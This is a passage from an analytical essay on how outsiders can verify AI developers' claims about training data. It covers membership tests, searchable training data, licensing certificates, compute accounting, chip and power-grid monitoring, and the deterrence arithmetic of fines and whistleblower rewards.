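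An owner with a lot of material can combine many weak signals. If training on an article raises its score by a tenth of the normal variation between articles (one standard deviation), comparing the scores of a single pair would correctly identify which article was used for training only about 53 percent of the time. But if a newspaper compares 1,000 suspect articles with 1,000 that the developer can't have seen, a difference this large between the averages would arise by chance only about once in 80 tries. With 5,000 in each group, chance is practically ruled out.

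Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *LLM Dataset Inference*. In their trials on the Pythia training data, it identified the datasets used for training without any false alarms. Their comparison texts came from the same sources as the training texts and differed from them only by chance. A newspaper's unpublished articles differ from its published ones by more than chance, because editors rejected them for a reason. If the rejected articles are clumsier, the model may predict the published ones more easily even if it trained on neither. The best fix is for newspapers to choose at random, in advance, which finished articles to hold back, though few will want to leave good stories unpublished.

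All these methods can support, at most, a claim that a model was trained on a given text. A test that finds nothing doesn't show that the developer left the text out, because these tests miss most texts that models did train on.

### Models with published training data

For a few models, an outsider can search the training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the data, code and checkpoints for its OLMo language models. Its search tool, OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), highlights word sequences in a model's answer that also appear in the training data and links to the documents that contain them.

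The tool uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining positions, so about 42 comparisons are enough to search 4 trillion tokens. An illustrator could search for her website, or a novelist for a distinctive sentence, within seconds and without asking permission.

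When training data is published, anyone can easily check whether it contains an exact sentence, which is far more than any of the large companies' summaries allow. Published data also helps research on closed models. Duan and colleagues needed it to measure how often the membership tests fail.

Some doubts remain even for OLMo:

- **Completeness.** The search covers only the data that Ai2 published. Outsiders can use the checkpoints and code to retrain segments of the run, but could still miss small additions.
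- **Rights.** As with OPEN-1B, finding a web page in the data doesn't show who owns it or whether they agreed.
- **Other models.** Some of the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 came from closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and nobody outside OpenAI can search what that was trained on.

There is no sign that Ai2 has hidden anything, and it would gain little by doing so. A company facing a $1.5 billion claim has much stronger reasons to leave something out. It also has a reason not to publish its data at all, because every copyright owner could then search the data for evidence.

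### Certificates for licensed data

A developer that has paid for its training data may want to tell customers so without publishing the data. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that Ed Newton-Rex founded in January 2024, certifies such developers. Newton-Rex had resigned from Stability AI over the company's view that training on copyrighted work without permission is fair use.

To get the certificate, a developer must show that it owns each item of training data, or that the item is licensed for the purpose, openly licensed or in the public domain. It must also have a process for checking the rights to the data, and keep records of what it used in each training run. Most of the first nine companies to qualify made music software. The first language model to qualify was a legal model called KL3M, in March 2024.

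Fairly Trained's staff review a written submission from the developer and can ask further questions. The published procedure doesn't include searching the training data or repeating any of the training. This keeps certification affordable for small firms, with fees of at most a few thousand dollars a year at launch, but the certificate depends heavily on the developer's honesty. A developer deceived by a data broker could also pass.

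The certificate still has some value, because the developer has to describe its sources to someone who knows what to ask, and can lose the certificate if the answers turn out to be false. Fairly Trained could make it considerably stronger by contacting a random sample of the licensors, which a regulator could also do. But the companies that apply are mostly those with nothing to hide, so we learn little from certification about the large developers that don't apply.

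### What an auditor can test now

What an auditor can establish depends mainly on access:

| Access | What the auditor can test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to a chatbot | Whether the model recites long passages | Low |
| Word probabilities or the weights | Whether it learned from planted markers, or from a large collection with a fair comparison set | Low, but the owner must prepare in advance |
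| Published training data | Whether an exact text is in that data | Almost nothing |
| A written submission | Whether the developer has a sensible process for licensing | At most a few thousand dollars a year |
| The developer's files, under court order | Where the data came from, and which works it included | About a year and millions of dollars |

Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities needed for the second row. An auditor with any of these kinds of access can find evidence that a developer used certain data, but only the last kind gives much chance of finding a large source that the developer has kept secret.

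Anthropic's statement about its released models would be a good one to audit next, because the lawyers have already identified nearly half a million of the books. An auditor with access to each released model's training data could search it for passages from those books. A match wouldn't prove that the copy was pirated, since Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of books, including all those the three authors sued over. The auditor would need the company's records of which file each training copy came from. Scanning errors might also help, because software that reads scanned pages makes mistakes that a pirated ebook wouldn't contain. Anthropic could still withhold part of the training data, so the auditor should also have some randomly chosen segments of each training run repeated.

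## What the cases share, where they differ and how claims can mislead

An auditor who searched Anthropic's files and also had parts of the training repeated could find things that either method alone would miss. Here are all ten cases side by side. The four links between the data and the customer are labelling, recording, training and serving. For medicines, labelling means that a pack is what its code or paperwork describes.

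| Case | Claim | Link checked | Who checks | Cost | Whom or what the checker must trust | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Inclusion, in broad terms | None | Nobody in particular | A few pages of writing | The developer | In force; large developers have posted summaries |
| EU summary | Completeness, by broad category | Recording, on paper only | The AI Office | Compiling the form | The developer's own records | 80 summaries, no reported fine |
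| American drug tracing | Origin of each pack | Labelling | Trading partners and FDA | New systems across an industry | Each firm's records | Nationwide; four warning letters |
| Safe Chain | Origin of each bottle (false) | Labelling | Manufacturers, then a court | Years of investigation | The manufacturers' sales records | Prison for three owners |
| European medicine verification | The pack is genuine and unused | Labelling | Pharmacists | About 11 million alerts a year | Manufacturers' uploads, other pharmacies' scans | About 10 billion packs a year |
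| Retraining segments | Completeness, within the segments checked | Training | A verifier with the data and a cluster | 2.3 percent of the training compute for 10 segments in 1,000 | Whoever runs the cluster | Research models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Completeness | Training, and in principle serving | Anyone with a laptop | Many times the training compute, unless sampled | The mathematics | Small models and adapters |
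| Hardware-signed records | Completeness | Recording and training | Anyone with the expected hashes | 10 to 20 percent more training time | Chip makers, and whoever holds the machines | Research models |
| Content Credentials | Origin of each file | Labelling | Anyone with the file | Very little per file | Signers and certificate issuers | 0.54 percent of news photos |
| Audits after training | Mostly inclusion | Labelling and recording from files, training from the model | Courts, experts, researchers | Almost nothing to millions of dollars | The developer, to hand over all its files | One $1.5 billion settlement |

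California and the EU have disclosure laws in force, but neither law includes a test of whether the listed data produced the weights. The three methods that test this have so far been used only on research models. Verifying which model a provider serves to users gets the least attention, although if the provider's claim about this is false, an auditor's findings about the training data may not apply to the model people are using.

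In three of the cases, outsiders exposed something hidden: the Texas clinic's purchases, Safe Chain's suppliers and Anthropic's pirated books. Each time, they used records kept for another purpose, such as treating patients, running a business or removing duplicate books. AI developers leave similar traces in electricity bills, cloud invoices, crawler logs and engineers' messages.

### Six ways to mislead

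A statement about training data can mislead people in at least six ways:

| How it misleads | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague categories | "Public and licensed data" | Nothing, because no evidence could contradict it |
| Omitted data | The list leaves out a pirated library | A search of the developer's files, a record that the training program itself signs, or retraining if the omission is large |
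| False origin from a supplier | A broker sells pirated novels with a forged licence | Asking the publisher named in the licence |
| Another model's outputs | A model that learned from pirated novels writes the training text | An audit of that other model |
| Narrow definition of the training run | The statement covers only fine-tuning | A chain of records back to random starting weights |
| Different model in service | An auditor approves one model and customers get another | Comparing the file's hash, or proofs for a random sample of replies |

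A developer can mislead in three of these ways without publishing anything false: by choosing vague words, training on another model's output, or describing only the last stage of training. Fines for false statements therefore can't prevent them. Regulators have to ask narrower questions, such as "Which models wrote your synthetic data, and what were those models trained on?" The EU's form comes close to requiring this information, but the data can't be traced past the first model whose developer published only broad categories.

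An account of how a model was trained can easily leave out another model it learned from. In its guidelines for general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) explains how developers should estimate the computing that went into a model. They must count the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, so a developer that generated 100 answers and kept 10 counts all 100. But when a developer trains a model to imitate a larger one, it can leave out the computing that went into the larger one. This rule helps decide which models count as especially risky, and doesn't limit what goes into the public summary. But a training-data statement with the same exclusion would leave out everything the larger model had learned from.

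A company that builds on someone else's model can leave out much more. It takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third as much computing as the original training, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's guide to the same guidelines. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, another company could train the model on almost 5 trillion more without having to publish a summary.

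A dataset's stated origin can be false without anyone having lied. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that documented licensing and attribution problems in widely used datasets. If a dataset doesn't name a publisher, people checking its origin have nobody to ask.

### How far the comparison with medicines holds

Investigators of false medicines have three advantages. They can count packs, compare the seller's records with the buyer's, and send a suspicious pack to a laboratory.

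Counting works badly for data, because a developer can use the same file any number of times. The Commission's guidelines include an unnamed model that processed about 10 trillion tokens during training. Its developer had only 61 billion different tokens and went through them 164 times, so the number of tokens processed would overstate the size of the collection by a factor of 164.

For some training data, another party holds matching records, such as a publisher's invoices or a website's log of crawler visits. But if a developer writes its own training text or downloads a pirate library, there is no seller whose accounts an auditor could check.

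A laboratory can detect that a product contains insulin instead of the drug on its label, but no test can distinguish a pirated ebook from an identical licensed copy. Data is easier to examine than medicine in another way, though. Testing a tablet destroys it, and nobody can test the tablets that patients have already swallowed. Software can search a whole training set for a novel years after training without damaging the data, provided the developer kept it and gives the auditor access.

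An hour of computing is probably the best equivalent of a vial. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data has a small physical footprint, while high-end chips have a relatively large one. A chip can do only a limited number of calculations in an hour, and each hour can be used only once. Often another company sold the hour, and nearly always another company sold the electricity. So a verifier could try to compare the amount of computing used with the amount declared, as FDA did with Botox.

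### Adding up the computing

The Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb for the number of operations, or single calculations, that it takes to train a large language model:

```
operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
```

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, training uses about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction.

Suppose a developer declares a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, and a meter shows that its chips performed 7.56 × 10²⁴ operations:

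```
declared     = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion  = 6.3 × 10²⁴
metered                                      = 7.56 × 10²⁴
unexplained  = 7.56 × 10²⁴ − 6.3 × 10²⁴      = 1.26 × 10²⁴
extra tokens = 1.26 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 70 billion) = 3 trillion
```

The developer had enough computing power to train on another 3 trillion tokens, about 110 times as much text as a collection of 200,000 novels.

It might still be entirely honest. There are several innocent explanations for a gap of 20 percent:

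- **Recomputation.** To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Recalculating everything would add a third to the total, so recalculating 60 percent of it would explain the whole gap.
- **Repetition.** The developer may have counted each document once but trained on a fifth of them twice.
- **Other work.** The same chips may have run evaluations, failed experiments, or the training of a separate model that grades answers.
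- **The meter.** No meter on a power cable counts operations. The verifier has to estimate them by multiplying the number of chips, the time, their top speed and the share of that speed they really achieved.

The last explanation is the most troublesome. At half the top speed of an H100 chip, 7.56 × 10²⁴ operations take about 4.2 million chip-hours, or three months on 2,000 chips. If the chips ran at 42 percent of their top speed instead, they did only 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in those hours, and there is no gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that the share of top speed that chips reach can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware.

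The Commission lets developers' own estimates be wrong by up to 30 percent. That margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model is above a threshold, but in this example it would let 4.5 trillion tokens go undeclared.

Even a perfect meter would not detect a swap of training data. Suppose the developer replaces 27 billion tokens of licensed novels with 27 billion tokens of pirated ones. The formula includes the number of tokens but not their content, so the total stays at exactly 6.3 × 10²⁴. If the developer added the pirated novels without removing the licensed ones, the total would rise by 0.18 percent, which is far too little to notice.

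Retraining can expose a swap, because different novels produce different weights, but only in the segments that the verifier repeats. The accounting covers the whole run but doesn't show what data it used. Using both methods would make it hard for a developer to hide a large extra dataset, though the developer could still hide a small one.

### Records the developer doesn't control

An account of the computing a developer used is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, so several researchers have worked on records of computing that a developer can't rewrite. This work goes back to Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes that governments keep a directory of who owns each high-end AI chip and that the chips save fingerprints of a model's weights at random moments. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips to check that the logging works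 and that the fingerprints match declared training runs.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take if there were 10 million such chips in the world and somebody secretly completed a training run of 10²⁵ operations, somewhat larger than the one in the example. To have a 90 percent chance of finding out within 30 days, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate is encouraging, but it assumes that every chip can log its own work, and many chips in use when Shavit wrote could not.

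Cloud companies already keep a simpler record, their invoices. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that no single training run can have used more computing than the customer rented in total. A regulator could compare the invoices with the developer's declaration. Like a data centre's second signature on a hardware report, this check helps only if the cloud company is independent of the developer.

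Two reports from 2025 turned the idea into a procedure. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, a verifier checks samples of the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The report also warns that most of the methods it covers need years of research first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that a dishonest operator might exaggerate its declared work to cover hidden work, for example by claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, so the verifier would have to look for duplicates.

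Researchers have begun to test the meters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter outside a data centre that claims only to be answering users' queries. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current of a real chip. The monitor found all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an operator of a large cluster would need a far more selective monitor or a way to combine the alarms.

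A developer could also train a model in a secret building. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) suggests looking for such sites through the electricity grid, since even 16 H100 chips with their cooling use about as much power as 20 American households. A similar method worked against cannabis growers in British Columbia, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year in the early 2010s. Because electricity that enters a line has to come out somewhere, the utility, BC Hydro, could detect theft by comparing the electricity leaving its substations with the amounts on customers' meters. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

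All these methods detect that training happened, not which data it used. A company that openly trains chatbots has no reason to hide that its chips are training something. Monitoring would help most when a developer defines the training run narrowly, because it could reveal an earlier run that the developer left out or a second model that wrote the training text. Shavit similarly points out that when a company publishes hashes of its training records, the hashes don't show that it hasn't trained other models.

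The independent records of the data itself have to come from suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes taking a random sample of a developer's data and asking where each item came from. The developer could give the item's position in a public dataset, get the supplier to confirm the delivery, or hand over the program that generated the item. A supplier might lie for a good customer, but a large fraud would need many such suppliers, and one of them might reveal it.

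Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, go much further and propose a national public trust that would collect data from the web and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would keep a copy of everything it supplied and check that developers who joined had used nothing else. Web pages now have no equivalent of Gilead's sales records, and the trust would provide something like them. But it would also put one institution in charge of what most models learn from, and Chan and colleagues recognise that developers might need the trust less as models write more of the training data.

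A large AI project involves hundreds of employees, who know things that no meter can measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a developer regularly send its staff to the verifier's office, each for the same length of time, so that the company can't tell who reported something. The verifier could show each employee the declarations about their own work and ask whether they are accurate. This method requires no new technology and could reveal any of the six kinds of misleading claim, even a vague one if the employee explains the facts behind it. It fails if the developer keeps the secret among a few loyal people, which is easier for one small dataset than for a whole training run.

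An auditor could bring these records together and would need a plan for unclear results like the 3 trillion tokens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends first asking for clarification and investigating more closely only if the answer is unsatisfactory. In the example, the auditor could ask for the logs of failed experiments and have a few of those experiments repeated.

### When cheating pays

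No check has to be perfect to deter a developer that weighs the costs. For such a developer, cheating pays if:

```
chance of detection × penalty < gain from cheating
```

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could save €100 million by using pirated books instead of licensing them. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be €600 million. The developer would expect to gain from cheating unless the chance of detection was at least one in six.

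If the books are in 10 of 1,000 segments and a verifier retrains 10, the chance of detecting them is about 10 percent. The expected fine is then €60 million, so the developer still gains €40 million on average. Retraining 19 segments would raise the chance to about 17.5 percent and the expected fine to €105 million, slightly more than the €100 million the developer gains from using the books.

A higher penalty has the same effect as more checking. If discovery also led to a copyright settlement of €1.4 billion, similar in size to Anthropic's, the total would be €2 billion and a 5 percent chance of discovery would be enough. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU can also restrict a model's access to the market, which might cost more than either the fine or the settlement. For a small company that takes in €20 million a year, the maximum fine of €15 million is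 three-quarters of its turnover.

Fining developers who didn't cheat weakens the deterrent. Suppose the regulator fines 20 percent of the developers who cheat but also 5 percent of those who don't. Cheating then raises a developer's chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points, which adds an average of €90 million to its fines, and the developer is better off using the pirated books. A regulator that fines developers for every unexplained gap in the computing could therefore deter less cheating than one that checks more carefully first.

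The chance of detection also grows with time, as employees leave and lawsuits uncover documents. If it is 4 percent a year, it reaches about 18 percent after five years and 34 percent after ten. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft rules the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. In this example, a second five years would be a stronger deterrent than a doubled maximum fine for a developer who expects the AI Office to lose interest.

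Doubling the fine would raise the expected cost from about €111 million to €222 million, slightly more than the €201 million for the longer period. But a larger fine would do little to deter a developer who thinks the case will run out of time.

The AI Office is unlikely to reach one in six through its own checks. Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the office doesn't check whether a developer used specific content. It will mostly depend on courts, rights holders and employees to find the evidence. Rewards could encourage employees to report what they know. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines they help it collect, and whistleblowing contributed to about $2 billion or more of its fines in 2023, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. At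 the same rates, an engineer who reported the pirated books would receive between €60 million and €180 million of a €600 million fine, and the developer would have to trust everyone who knew about the books to turn that down.
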